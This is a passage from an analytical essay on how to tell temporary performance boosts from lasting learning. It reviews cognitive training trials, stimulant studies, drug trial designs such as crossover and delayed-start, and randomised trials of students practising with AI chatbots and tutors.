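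Supporters point to other benefits. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (2025) lists studies linking speed training to 48 percent fewer at-fault car crashes, fewer falls and less depression. The crash result looks weaker alongside *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, which reports that ACTIVE participants with speed or reasoning training had fewer crashes that were their fault but more that were not, and no overall reduction. Even a 2019 symposium on the trial, Gross, Rebok and Boot's *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, started from the premise that cognitive training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

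### Does the dementia result count against the sceptics?

In February 2026, a 20-year follow-up of ACTIVE linked speed training to a 25 percent lower risk of a dementia diagnosis. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Claims-Based Diagnosed Dementia over 20 Years*, matched 2,021 participants to insurance records from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, so they could follow people who had left the study. In the comparison group, 239 of 491 people (49 percent) received a dementia diagnosis.

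The results are *hazard ratios*, which compare the rate of new diagnoses in two groups. A ratio of 0.75 means a rate 25 percent lower. None of the three training groups as a whole differed reliably from the comparison group:

| Training | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.02 |
| Reasoning | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Speed | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |

The 25 percent figure applies to the speed-trained people who got booster sessions. People who completed at least eight of the ten original sessions were eligible for boosters about one and three years later, and the researchers randomly chose who got them. Speed-trained people who got boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.75 relative to the comparison group, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.95. The ratio was 1.01 for those who were eligible but did not get boosters.

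Comparing the boosted subgroup with the whole comparison group is not a fair test. The statistician Baptiste Leurent pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction to Study Looking at Cognitive Training and Dementia* that the comparison group includes people who would have been too ill or unmotivated to finish eight sessions, while the boosted group does not. The trial's figures suggest this matters. Across the three kinds of training, 52 percent of people who did not finish enough sessions were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43 percent of those who did.

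Coe and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between eligible people who were chosen for speed boosters and those who weren't. The ratio was 0.81, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.00, which is at the edge of statistical significance. The ratios were 0.91 for reasoning boosters and 0.95 for memory boosters. Chance could easily produce differences this small between the three ratios, so the trial provides little evidence that speed boosters work better than the other two.

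The researchers also did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The interval for the headline result implies a *p*-value of about 0.02. With six boosted and unboosted subgroups, a simple correction would require a value below about 0.008. The boosters were part of the trial from the start, but the public plan for this analysis did not mention them, which Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed training.

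An earlier analysis found a 29 percent lower risk of dementia after ten years for people assigned to speed training. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives the confidence interval as 0.50 to 0.998, so that result was borderline too. It points in the same direction but is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same participants.

Researchers differ widely on the new result. Marilyn Albert, its corresponding author, told Thomson that it answers the question of whether brain training is beneficial. Torkel Klingberg, a neuroscientist who works on memory training, thought the analysis seemed rigorous. Walter Boot, the psychologist who had criticised comparison groups in brain-training research, warned that ACTIVE had examined many outcomes and that some would look meaningful by chance. He also told LaMotte (2026), a CNN reporter,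 that people can remember how to ride a bicycle for 20 years, but it is unclear how cycling or speed training would reduce dementia.

The NIH's *Cognitive Speed Training over Weeks May Delay the Diagnosis of Dementia* (2026) mentions two possible explanations: only the speed training adapted to each person's performance, and it relied on automatic rather than deliberate thinking. Because the speed training differed from the others in both ways, ACTIVE can't show which difference mattered, if either did.

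A real reduction in dementia would surprise the sceptics, because a medical diagnosis 20 years later is so unlike a computer game. But they could still be right about general ability. Speed training did not improve memory or reasoning in ACTIVE, so any protection would have to come about some other way, perhaps by keeping people active and sociable for longer. The evidence justifies another trial, with boosters named in advance as the treatment and dementia as the outcome, but it gives little reason to expect that practising one mental skill will improve others.

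### Test scores and underlying ability

Even an improvement on an untrained reasoning test need not mean that someone reasons better. Psychologists use tests to estimate abilities they can't observe directly, and a score depends on other things too. A simple model for a test *j* is

score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × ability + skill specific to test *j* + chance,

where *a*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on the ability. Someone who learns that the answer to a pattern puzzle often involves rotating a shape has gained specific skill. Her score will rise, and a researcher who uses only that test could mistake this for an increase in ability.

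Several different tests of the same ability help to separate the two. Suppose a school gives three reasoning tests that depend equally on ability, before and after two courses. These are the average gains over a comparison group, in invented points:

| | Course that improves reasoning | Course that teaches one kind of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 2 | 6 |
| Shape puzzles | 2 | 0 |
| Word problems | 2 | 0 |
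| Average | 2 | 2 |

The average is the same for both courses, so the school would need to look at the individual tests. Combining tests reduces chance variation and dilutes a gain on any single test, but doesn't remove that gain. The tests must also use different kinds of task, because three sets of letter puzzles would all have risen by 6.

ACTIVE's speed score combined three tasks from a single test, the Useful Field of View, which asks people to identify and locate briefly displayed images, much as the training did. The reasoning tests included letter series, which people had practised in the sessions. The large gains on these tests are strong evidence of near transfer, but they can't show that speed or reasoning improved in general. The training made no difference to performance on the everyday tasks, which were a better test of general improvement.

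Training can even change what a test measures. Recalling a list of words normally tests memory, but after a course on mnemonics it may mainly test how well someone applies the technique. If so, two people may reach the same score through different abilities, and the score may no longer predict how well either of them remembers a conversation.

### A ladder of tests

These results suggest testing a skill at increasing distances from practice. For the nursing student, the tests might look like this:

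| Test | Example | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The drip problems she practised | She remembers the answers or the method |
| New items | Drip problems with different numbers | She can apply the method |
| New problem type | A drip has run too fast for an hour, and she has to find the new rate | She can adapt the method |
| New setting | A simulated ward with interruptions and no hint about which calculation to do | She can recognise when she needs the method and use it |

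The school should compare the groups' unassisted scores at each step. A student's own scores would probably fall from the first test to the last even if she had learned a great deal, because the later tests are harder. Suppose the school compares two AI tutors with ordinary practice and finds these retained gains, in points:

| Test | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | 12 | 6 |
| New items | 8 | 6 |
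| New problem type | 1 | 4 |
| New setting | 0 | 3 |

A school that tested only the practised problems would choose Tutor A, even though Tutor B's students learned more that they could use elsewhere. Trials tend to stop at the early steps because those tests are cheap and their larger effects can be detected with fewer people.

The school could also add a test that the tutoring should not affect, such as a vocabulary quiz, as ACTIVE did when it tested each group on abilities it had not practised. If the AI group did better on that too, extra effort or chance differences between the groups would be a more likely explanation than transfer.

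A poor result on the simulated ward would be harder to interpret, because the ward differs from the classroom in several ways. The student may not have recognised the problem, or she may have recognised it and been interrupted. To help find out which happened, the school could give her the same ward problem in a quiet room, and then again with a hint about which calculation to use.

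## What remains when an aid is withdrawn?

The retained gains on that ladder all come from unassisted tests, so the school also has to decide how and when to take the AI away. Drug researchers face a similar problem, because a drug may relieve a symptom only while it is in the body, or it may cause a lasting change. They have developed several trial designs to distinguish these effects, but some fail when people learn.

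### Drugs that help for a few hours

Stimulants come close to being an aid that acts only while it is present. Some healthy people take modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, or methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in the hope of working or studying better. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a stimulant with a placebo in rested adults. These are the differences in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the effect was statistically significant:

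| | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Updating working memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Resisting automatic responses | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.21 would put the average person on methylphenidate above about 58 percent of people on placebo. The true effects may be smaller, because 22 papers lacked usable data and many of them reported no benefit. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) gives a similar estimate for modafinil, 0.10 across 19 trials.

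Roberts and colleagues' overall estimate for dextroamphetamine is as large as their estimate for methylphenidate but less precise, with a 95 percent interval of −0.06 to 0.47. They conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but with this interval a small benefit remains possible.

An earlier review by Repantis and colleagues (2010) found that methylphenidate improved memory and modafinil improved attention. Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, give the memory effect as 1.4 standard deviations, over three times the later estimate for recall. That would lift the average person above 92 percent of people on placebo, which is hard to believe. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, found that modafinil improved attention and learning more consistently on complex tests than on basic ones. They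 did not pool the findings, so their review offers little evidence about the size of the benefit.

The 2020 estimates all come from short-term use. They resemble the 20 points that AI immediately added for nursing students who had practised alone, and they can't show how people would perform after taking a stimulant for months and then stopping.

### More effort, worse choices

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested stimulants on a harder task than most of these studies used. Forty volunteers saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to find the most valuable combination within a knapsack's weight limit. Choosing the items with the most value for their weight is a sensible start but often misses the best combination. At each of four sessions, at least a week apart, the volunteers took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo without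 knowing which.

The volunteers solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not reliably change that. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could be due to chance. On all three drugs, each move added less value than on placebo, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less. People's first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they searched less systematically. Time and activity were therefore poor measures of whether the drugs helped.

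People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. Regression to the mean could explain part of this drop, although Bowman and colleagues reject it because the order of the sessions was random. Someone who did well on placebo partly by luck will tend to do less well in any other session, whatever the order. But luck alone would bring such people back towards the average, not below it, so the reversal may be real. The sample of 40 people is too small to measure it well.

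### Gains that outlast the dose

People who learn something while taking a stimulant can remember more of it after the drug wears off. In Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, 16 men learned lists of 72 words, once on methylphenidate and once on placebo. When telephoned 24 hours after each session, they recalled an average of 20.7 words learned on methylphenidate and 14.1 learned on placebo. This is a retained gain, because little of the drug would have been left in their bodies by then. They had also recalled more words about 20 minutes after learning them (38.7 compared with 31.0), so the drug may have helped them learn more words initially. Modafinil and caffeine, tested in two other groups, had no reliable effect on recall the next day.

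Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine. The drugs improved memory by 0.20 standard deviations on tests within half an hour of learning and, according to Caviola and Faber, by 0.45 on tests an hour to a week later. The larger figure shows signs of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. People tested after only an hour would also still have had the drug in their bodies. Even so, stimulants are not a pure example of an aid whose benefits end when it is withdrawn.

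### State-dependent learning

People can sometimes recall what they learned only in the condition in which they learned it, which psychologists call *state-dependent learning*. *State-dependent memory and its modulation by different brain areas and neurotransmitters* describes work by Overton in 1964, in which a response learned under a drug reappeared only when the drug was given again. If aids had the same effect, a poor unassisted score would understate what a person had learned.

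Testing whether memory is state-dependent takes four groups, one for each combination of drug or placebo at study and at recall. In *Amphetamine Fails to Alter Cued Recollection of Emotional Images* (Weafer, Gallo and de Wit, 2014), 80 adults took either amphetamine or a placebo before studying 144 short descriptions, half of them followed by a picture. Two days later, they took amphetamine or a placebo again and tried to remember which descriptions had come with pictures. If memory were state-dependent, people in the same state both times should have done better, but their accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for people whose state had changed. With 40 people on each side of this comparison, the trial had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate one. Other human studies, including studies of alcohol and cannabis, have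 had conflicting results.

Weafer and colleagues' four groups match the four cells of the nursing example, where state-dependent learning would show up as a positive interaction. The 13-point interaction in that example could therefore mean that students who practised with AI had become better at using it, or that they found it harder to recall what they knew when the AI was absent. The chat window and the AI's usual phrasing could work as reminders, even though an AI doesn't alter anyone's body chemistry. To check, the school could test some students on paper and others in the chat window with the replies switched off. If the second group did better, part of the removal drop would come from the change of setting.

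### Crossover trials

In a *crossover trial*, each person works under both conditions, in random order. Bowman's and Repantis's experiments both used this design. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between people and allows a smaller sample. A *washout* separates the two periods, with a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. An effect that persists into the next period is called *carryover*.

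A week is more than enough time for a single dose of a stimulant to wear off. But people don't forget what they have learned at a predictable rate, and a gap long enough for them to forget it would erase the learning that a school wants to measure.

Suppose half the nursing students use AI for a month and then work alone for a month, while the other half do the reverse. They take a test at the end of each month, with AI if they had it that month. Let *m* be the average score after a month alone, *a* the points that AI adds while students have it, *g* the general improvement between the two months, and *c* the carryover from an AI month into the next. The average scores are:

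| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| **AI first** | *m* + *a* | *m* + *g* + *c* |
| **AI second** | *m* | *m* + *g* + *a* |

The score with AI minus the score without it is *a* − *g* − *c* in the first group and *a* + *g* in the second. Averaging the two gives

estimated effect = *a* − *c*/2.

The general improvement cancels out, but the carryover still affects the estimate. If AI adds 20 points while students have it, but a month of using it leaves them 8 points worse when they work alone, then *c* = −8 and the trial's estimate is 24, so the harm makes the AI look better. If the students instead take both tests without AI, and a month of AI practice adds a lasting 8 points, then *a* and *c* are both 8 and the estimate is only 4.

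The school could estimate *c* by adding up each student's two scores and comparing the groups, because the totals differ by exactly *c*. But this compares different people, so it needs the larger sample that the crossover was meant to avoid. Assigning each student to one condition throughout would be simpler. Weafer and colleagues used separate groups partly to avoid such order effects.

Crossover trials are still useful for measuring how much faster people work with AI today, if the tasks are short, differ between sessions and teach people little.

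### Withdrawing the aid from a random half

In a *randomised withdrawal trial*, everyone starts on the drug, then a randomly chosen half stay on it while the rest switch to a placebo. If the people who switched get worse, the drug was still helping. If they don't, its benefit may have lasted, but the drug may also be slow to leave the body, or may never have worked. Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease*, add that it can be unethical to take away a treatment that may be helping.

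A hospital could give an AI system to all its nurses for three months and then remove it from a random half. Comparing the two halves at the same time, one with the AI and one without, would measure the removal drop. This design could not measure the retained gain, because no group practised without AI during the three months.

The hospital could learn more by waiting another month and then testing everyone without AI. Both halves would have had the same first three months, so a difference would show how a month of working alone affects unassisted skill. If the nurses who lost the AI did better, working alone had restored or built some skill.

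The design has two other weaknesses. Nurses who disliked the AI might leave before the random split, so the result would apply mainly to those who were comfortable with it. The nurses who lost the AI would also know they had lost it, and some of the drop might come from losing something they were used to, as with regular coffee drinkers in caffeine trials.

### Delayed-start trials

Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases get worse over years, and a drug could help by relieving symptoms or by slowing the decline. *How to optimize the treatment of early stage Parkinson's disease* explains that taking patients off the drug long enough to find out which is impractical and ethically difficult. In a *delayed-start trial*, a random half of the patients take the drug from the beginning. The others take a placebo first and then switch to the drug, so everyone is on it by the end.

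Imagine that untreated patients worsen by 1 point a month on a symptom scale. One drug immediately takes 4 points off the symptoms but doesn't slow the decline. Another does nothing at once but slows the decline to 0.6 points a month. Late starters switch to the drug after 10 months. These are the points by which patients have worsened:

| | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptom relief:** early starters | 6 | 16 |
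| **Symptom relief:** late starters | 10 | 16 |
| **Slower decline:** early starters | 6 | 12 |
| **Slower decline:** late starters | 10 | 16 |

An ordinary 10-month trial could not distinguish the two drugs. In the second phase, late starters on the symptom-relieving drug catch up with the early starters, while late starters on the other drug stay 4 points behind.

The best-known example is ADAGIO, a trial of the Parkinson's drug rasagiline, reported in *A double-blind, delayed-start trial of rasagiline in Parkinson's disease* (Olanow, Rascol and colleagues, 2009). The trial assigned 1,176 untreated patients to take 1 or 2 milligrams of the drug a day, either for 72 weeks or for 36 weeks after 36 weeks of placebo. A dose passed only if it slowed patients' decline in the first phase, early starters were better off at the end, and late starters were not catching up. *A Novel Approach to Delayed-Start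 Analyses for Demonstrating Disease-Modifying Effects* describes a method that uses these three tests but leaves out the first 12 weeks of each phase, so that the onset of symptom relief is not mistaken for a slower decline.

The 1-milligram dose passed all three tests, but the 2-milligram dose did not. On the higher dose, early starters worsened by 3.47 points by the end and late starters by 3.11, a difference that could easily be chance. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent interval for the difference from about 1.0 point in favour of starting early to 1.7 points against it.

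That is hard to reconcile with TEMPO, an earlier trial of 404 patients. *Controversies in Neurology* reports that early starters in TEMPO were about 2 points better off after a year, and argues that symptom relief alone can't explain the difference. TEMPO's late starters took 2 milligrams, the dose that failed in ADAGIO, after a delay of only six months. If starting early slowed the disease, ADAGIO's longer delay should have produced at least as large a difference.

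In October 2011, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 17–0 that the manufacturer had not shown that rasagiline delays Parkinson's disease, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Advisory Panel Says Azilect Not Effective to Delay Parkinson’s Disease* (2011). MDedge reported that one adviser called the data promising but "just not compelling". That judgment seems right, because the two doses gave conflicting results and nobody had predicted that the lower one would work better.

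The design itself is also open to objection. *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* points out that early relief of symptoms might prevent the body from compensating in harmful ways, which would keep early starters ahead even if the drug never acted on the disease.

Hazan and colleagues still rank the delayed start as the best design for showing a lasting change in Alzheimer's disease. One version requires the final difference between the groups to be at least half the difference at the end of the first phase, though they note that this threshold is arbitrary. They are more critical of recent long-term claims for the drugs lecanemab and donanemab, which rely on unblinded follow-up or on comparisons with patients outside the trial. Another drug, hydromethylthionine, failed in a randomised trial but later appeared to work when researchers compared the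 treated patients with an outside group. Comparing today's AI-using students with students from before ChatGPT could likewise show an effect that a randomised trial would not.

### Late starters can learn too

A nursing school could run a delayed-start trial by giving half its students AI in September and the rest in January, then testing everyone with AI in June. If the September group did better, its extra months with AI would have left some lasting advantage, either in nursing or in using AI. If the January group did better, its months of working without AI would have been more useful.

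Equal scores would be harder to interpret than in a drug trial. Researchers using the medical version assume that a late starter can't recover what the disease has already taken, but a student who learns to calculate doses in spring may eventually know how to do it as well as one who learned in autumn. The January group could therefore catch up even if the September group's learning was real and lasting.

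A student can give up AI for an hour much more easily than a patient can give up medication for months, so the school could test everyone without AI in December, before the second group gets it, and measure the retained gain directly. A delayed start is most useful to an employer that is introducing AI in stages anyway and doesn't want to take it away from anyone for long.

### The guidance hypothesis

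Many researchers who studied movement judged feedback by how well people performed while they were getting it. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued that this confuses a temporary benefit with learning, and that researchers should test all groups later under the same conditions, such as without feedback.

The *guidance hypothesis* is that feedback steers people towards the right movement, but people who get it after every attempt may come to depend on it. They correct whatever error the feedback shows and pay less attention to how the movement felt. Once the feedback stops, they have to rely mostly on that feeling.

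Winstein and Schmidt tested this in 1990 by teaching people to move a lever in a set pattern. In one experiment, one group learned their error after every attempt, while another learned it after only half of their attempts, and less often as practice went on. The two groups were about equally accurate during practice, but the group that had received less feedback was more accurate on a test without feedback the next day. The 1968 joystick experiment, in which physically guided learners fell behind six weeks later, fits the same explanation.

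Beginners need some feedback because they may not know what they are doing wrong. An AI tutor could reduce its help gradually, explaining each step in the first week, giving hints in the second and only checking answers in the third. A trial could compare this schedule with full help throughout, then test both groups without AI.

Lever experiments are only a rough guide to the likely results of such a trial. Feedback on a movement comes after the learner has tried it, but a chatbot can give the answer before a student tries. If dependence comes from skipping the attempt, chatbots could produce more of it than feedback does. An AI that waits for the student's answer before responding would be closer to the feedback in the lever experiments.

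### Immediate tests, delayed tests and relearning

A single unassisted test leaves out much of what happens after an aid is removed. Suppose nursing students practise with AI, practise alone or do not practise at all. The school tests them straight away and again four weeks later, then counts how many unaided practice problems they need before they can score 70. The figures are invented:

| | Practice with AI | Practice alone | No practice |
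|---|---|---|---|
| Score straight away | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Score four weeks later | 50 | 62 | 40 |
| Problems needed to reach 70 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The immediate test measures what students can do while the session is still fresh in their minds, along with any disruption from losing the AI. On this test, practising with the AI left no gain over practising alone.

The delayed test also measures forgetting, and the retained gain falls to −12. If one group uses AI for all its other coursework during the intervening four weeks, for example, the difference will also include the effect of that use.

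Relearning can reveal knowledge that neither score shows. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in the 1880s by how much less work he needed to learn a list a second time. He called the difference *savings*:

savings = 1 − (practice needed now / practice a beginner needs).

The savings are 1 − 6/20, or 70 percent, for students who practised with AI and 80 percent for those who practised alone. On the delayed test, the AI group has lost most of its 30-point advantage over beginners, but it can regain that advantage with less than a third of the practice.

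The most important result depends on how long people will be without the aid. If a hospital's AI system fails for an afternoon, patients depend on what the nurses can do immediately, but how quickly the nurses relearn their skills matters more if the failure lasts a month.

Practice on one test can affect results on the next, so the relearning exercise should come last. A random half of each group could skip the immediate test, to show whether taking it changed the later results.

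## Do students learn when they practise with AI?

In many trials, students have practised with an AI system and then taken a test without it. In some trials they learned less than students who practised alone, and in others they learned more.

The best-known study is Bastani and colleagues' 2025 trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, the students practised mathematics with a textbook alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints but not answers. Each session also included an exam without AI. According to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*, practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than with the textbook alone. On the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, while the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower.

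The textbook group averaged about 29 points out of 100 in practice, so the tutor raised scores by roughly 36 points while students had it, but by almost nothing afterwards. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged the tutor very successful. The chatbot group's 5.4-point loss on the exam equals 0.19 standard deviations, but this estimate is uncertain because the trial had few classes.

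Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the teachers' guidance and instructions to withhold answers. The trial can't show which of these differences prevented the loss.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so anyone could get the answer at once by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The second experiment added a short test before practice, and the third used reading-comprehension questions instead of fractions. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and people could skip any problem.

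These are the results on the last three problems:

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| **Solved** after practice with AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| **Solved** after practice alone | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| **Skipped** after practice with AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| **Skipped** after practice alone | 11% | 7% | 1% |

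In all three experiments, the retained gain was negative (−17, −6 and −13 points) and the AI group skipped more problems, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, so that everyone left could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group. Suppose the AI group had just as many weak participants, about 44 more than the researchers removed, and none of them solved any of the last three problems. The rest of the AI group would then have averaged 75 percent on those problems, slightly above the comparison group. This assumption is extreme, but it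 shows that the exclusions alone could have produced the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and fixed it in the second experiment by using the test before practice to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people (12 and 13 percent). The gap shrank to 6 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 12, which is the better estimate for fractions.

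The test was also very short, with only three problems. In both fraction experiments, one of the three, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. People who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over people who had asked for the answer, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions.

### Lost learning, lost motivation or the shock of removal?

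The AI group may have done worse because GPT-5 did the work that would have refreshed their memory of fractions. They may also have lost motivation, or suddenly losing the AI may have distracted them for a few minutes. Only the first is a failure to learn, but all three could lower scores on a test that starts as soon as the AI is removed.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence because wrong answers carried no penalty. But participants were paid a flat $3.40 whether or not they answered correctly. Someone who had just watched an AI finish problems in seconds might reasonably decide that solving three more by hand wasn't worth the effort. They might try much harder in an exam that counted.

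Skipping can explain only part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 3 percentage points higher and its solve rate was 6 points lower. Even if the group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, half the gap would remain. The proportions are similar in the other two experiments. Low effort could still account for some of the remainder, since people can also rush or guess.

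The instructions may have contributed to a difference in effort. In the second experiment, the comparison group was "highly" encouraged to use pen and paper and take its time, while the AI group was told to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. People who already had pen and paper in front of them would probably keep using them on the last three problems.

Participants were told in the instructions that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones, so its removal was not a complete surprise. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group lost a sidebar that contained only worked examples they had already seen or general test-taking tips, which is a much smaller loss than an assistant that can answer every problem.

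Three changes would help separate the explanations. Paying students for correct answers would reduce the effect of low motivation, and testing them the next day would give any shock time to wear off. Another group could practise fractions alone, then use the AI for a few vocabulary questions before losing it. If this group also did badly on the fractions, missed practice could not be the reason.

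### Did asking for answers do the damage?

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison does not establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is not. The 37 who ignored the AI had much the same practice as the comparison group but scored 12 percentage points higher on the test. They were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with. The four groups scored similarly before practice, but on only three easy problems, too few to rule out such differences.

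The same difficulty affects *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 132 people solved logic puzzles alone for 8 minutes, then with or without a simulated AI for 20 minutes, then alone for another 8. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order. For a small penalty, the AI would reveal the correct positions of one object or three, depending on the group.

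People who asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles did much worse afterwards than non-users with similar starting scores. They placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 5.0 objects and 78 seconds for non-users. But people who were struggling presumably asked for more help, and matching the groups on 8 minutes of earlier puzzles can't fully correct for that.

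The randomly assigned groups differed less. People who could see three positions did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI. People who could see only one did somewhat worse, but this may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). If seeing more of the answer harmed learning, the people who saw three positions should have done worse than those who saw one.

### Trials in which students learned more

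Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI, and nearly everyone who used it chose ChatGPT. All the students then took a five-question test without AI. The AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the comparison group, which averaged 56 percent. A week later, on ten new questions, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations.

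Only about two-thirds of the AI group actually used AI, so the immediate effect of using it was probably nearer 10 points.

The later test is more convincing. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about 2 of the 6.7 points. Ninety-seven percent of the students came back for the second session, and correct answers on both tests earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, so they had some reason to try.

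The essays written with AI were hardly better than the others. A week later, when everyone wrote a new essay without AI, the AI group wrote more clearly and stayed closer to the question. Graders also rated its essays slightly higher overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a similar benefit with 334 students in Berlin. The students spent 25 minutes with an economics textbook and then immediately took a 25-question test, earning €0.25 per correct answer. Those who had a GPT-4 tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the book.

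Nobody in this trial could take notes or highlight the text, so the Berlin tutor might have had a smaller advantage over students who could study in their usual way. In an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues with 344 pupils in England, pupils who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only a chatbot, whether or not the note-takers also had the chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

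Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave their AI tutor a harder comparison, an active-learning class where students work through problems together with help from instructors. In their trial, 194 students in a Harvard physics course did one lesson with the tutor and another in the class. Their median learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor, and they took less time. The tutor worked from the instructors' solutions and took students through them a step at a time. The students took the test straight after each lesson, so the advantage may not have lasted.

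A Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, 42 of them on tools for students. One of the favourable results it describes comes from a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, which Google helped to run. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. The Gemini lessons also included pair work, goals set by the teacher and class discussion, so the AI may not account for the whole gain.

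In a smaller experiment by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 US high-school students learned neuroscience from either an AI-adapted textbook or an ordinary digital one. The AI group did better both immediately and three to seven days later. But the AI version also had quizzes and feedback, which might have helped even if no AI had written them.

The review's largest trial of an AI tutor for individual practice found almost no benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues added a tutor that gave hints and explanations to a mathematics program used by 6,997 pupils in 20 US schools. The pupils worked more slowly, answered fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. When pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, the tutor improved their performance on one practised item but not on the broader test.

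An average across these trials would not be very informative. Contractor and Reyes pooled their results with those of 13 other experiments and found a mean gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the individual estimates vary widely. Other averages deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them had found a benefit, but the audit found serious flaws in the research.

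### How long do the differences last?

Few researchers have waited more than a week to test students. Contractor and Reyes mention two other trials with delayed tests, and both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. One tested cover-letter writing after 24 hours, and the other tested changes to computer code after a week.

The trial with the longest delay between practice and test was by Barcaui (2025), who had Brazilian business students prepare a presentation about AI with ChatGPT or with traditional materials. A surprise test 45 days later covered the concepts, and among the 85 students included in the results, the ChatGPT group did worse.

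The ChatGPT group also reported preparing for only 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. They may have learned as much per hour and stopped sooner. Participants in the Berlin trial could not leave early, and at Middlebury both groups spent about 33 minutes, so any benefit of AI there had to come from using the time better.

For a university deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, the lost study hours are part of ChatGPT's effect. Testing whether students learn as much in an hour with AI as in an hour without it requires a trial in which both groups study for the same amount of time.

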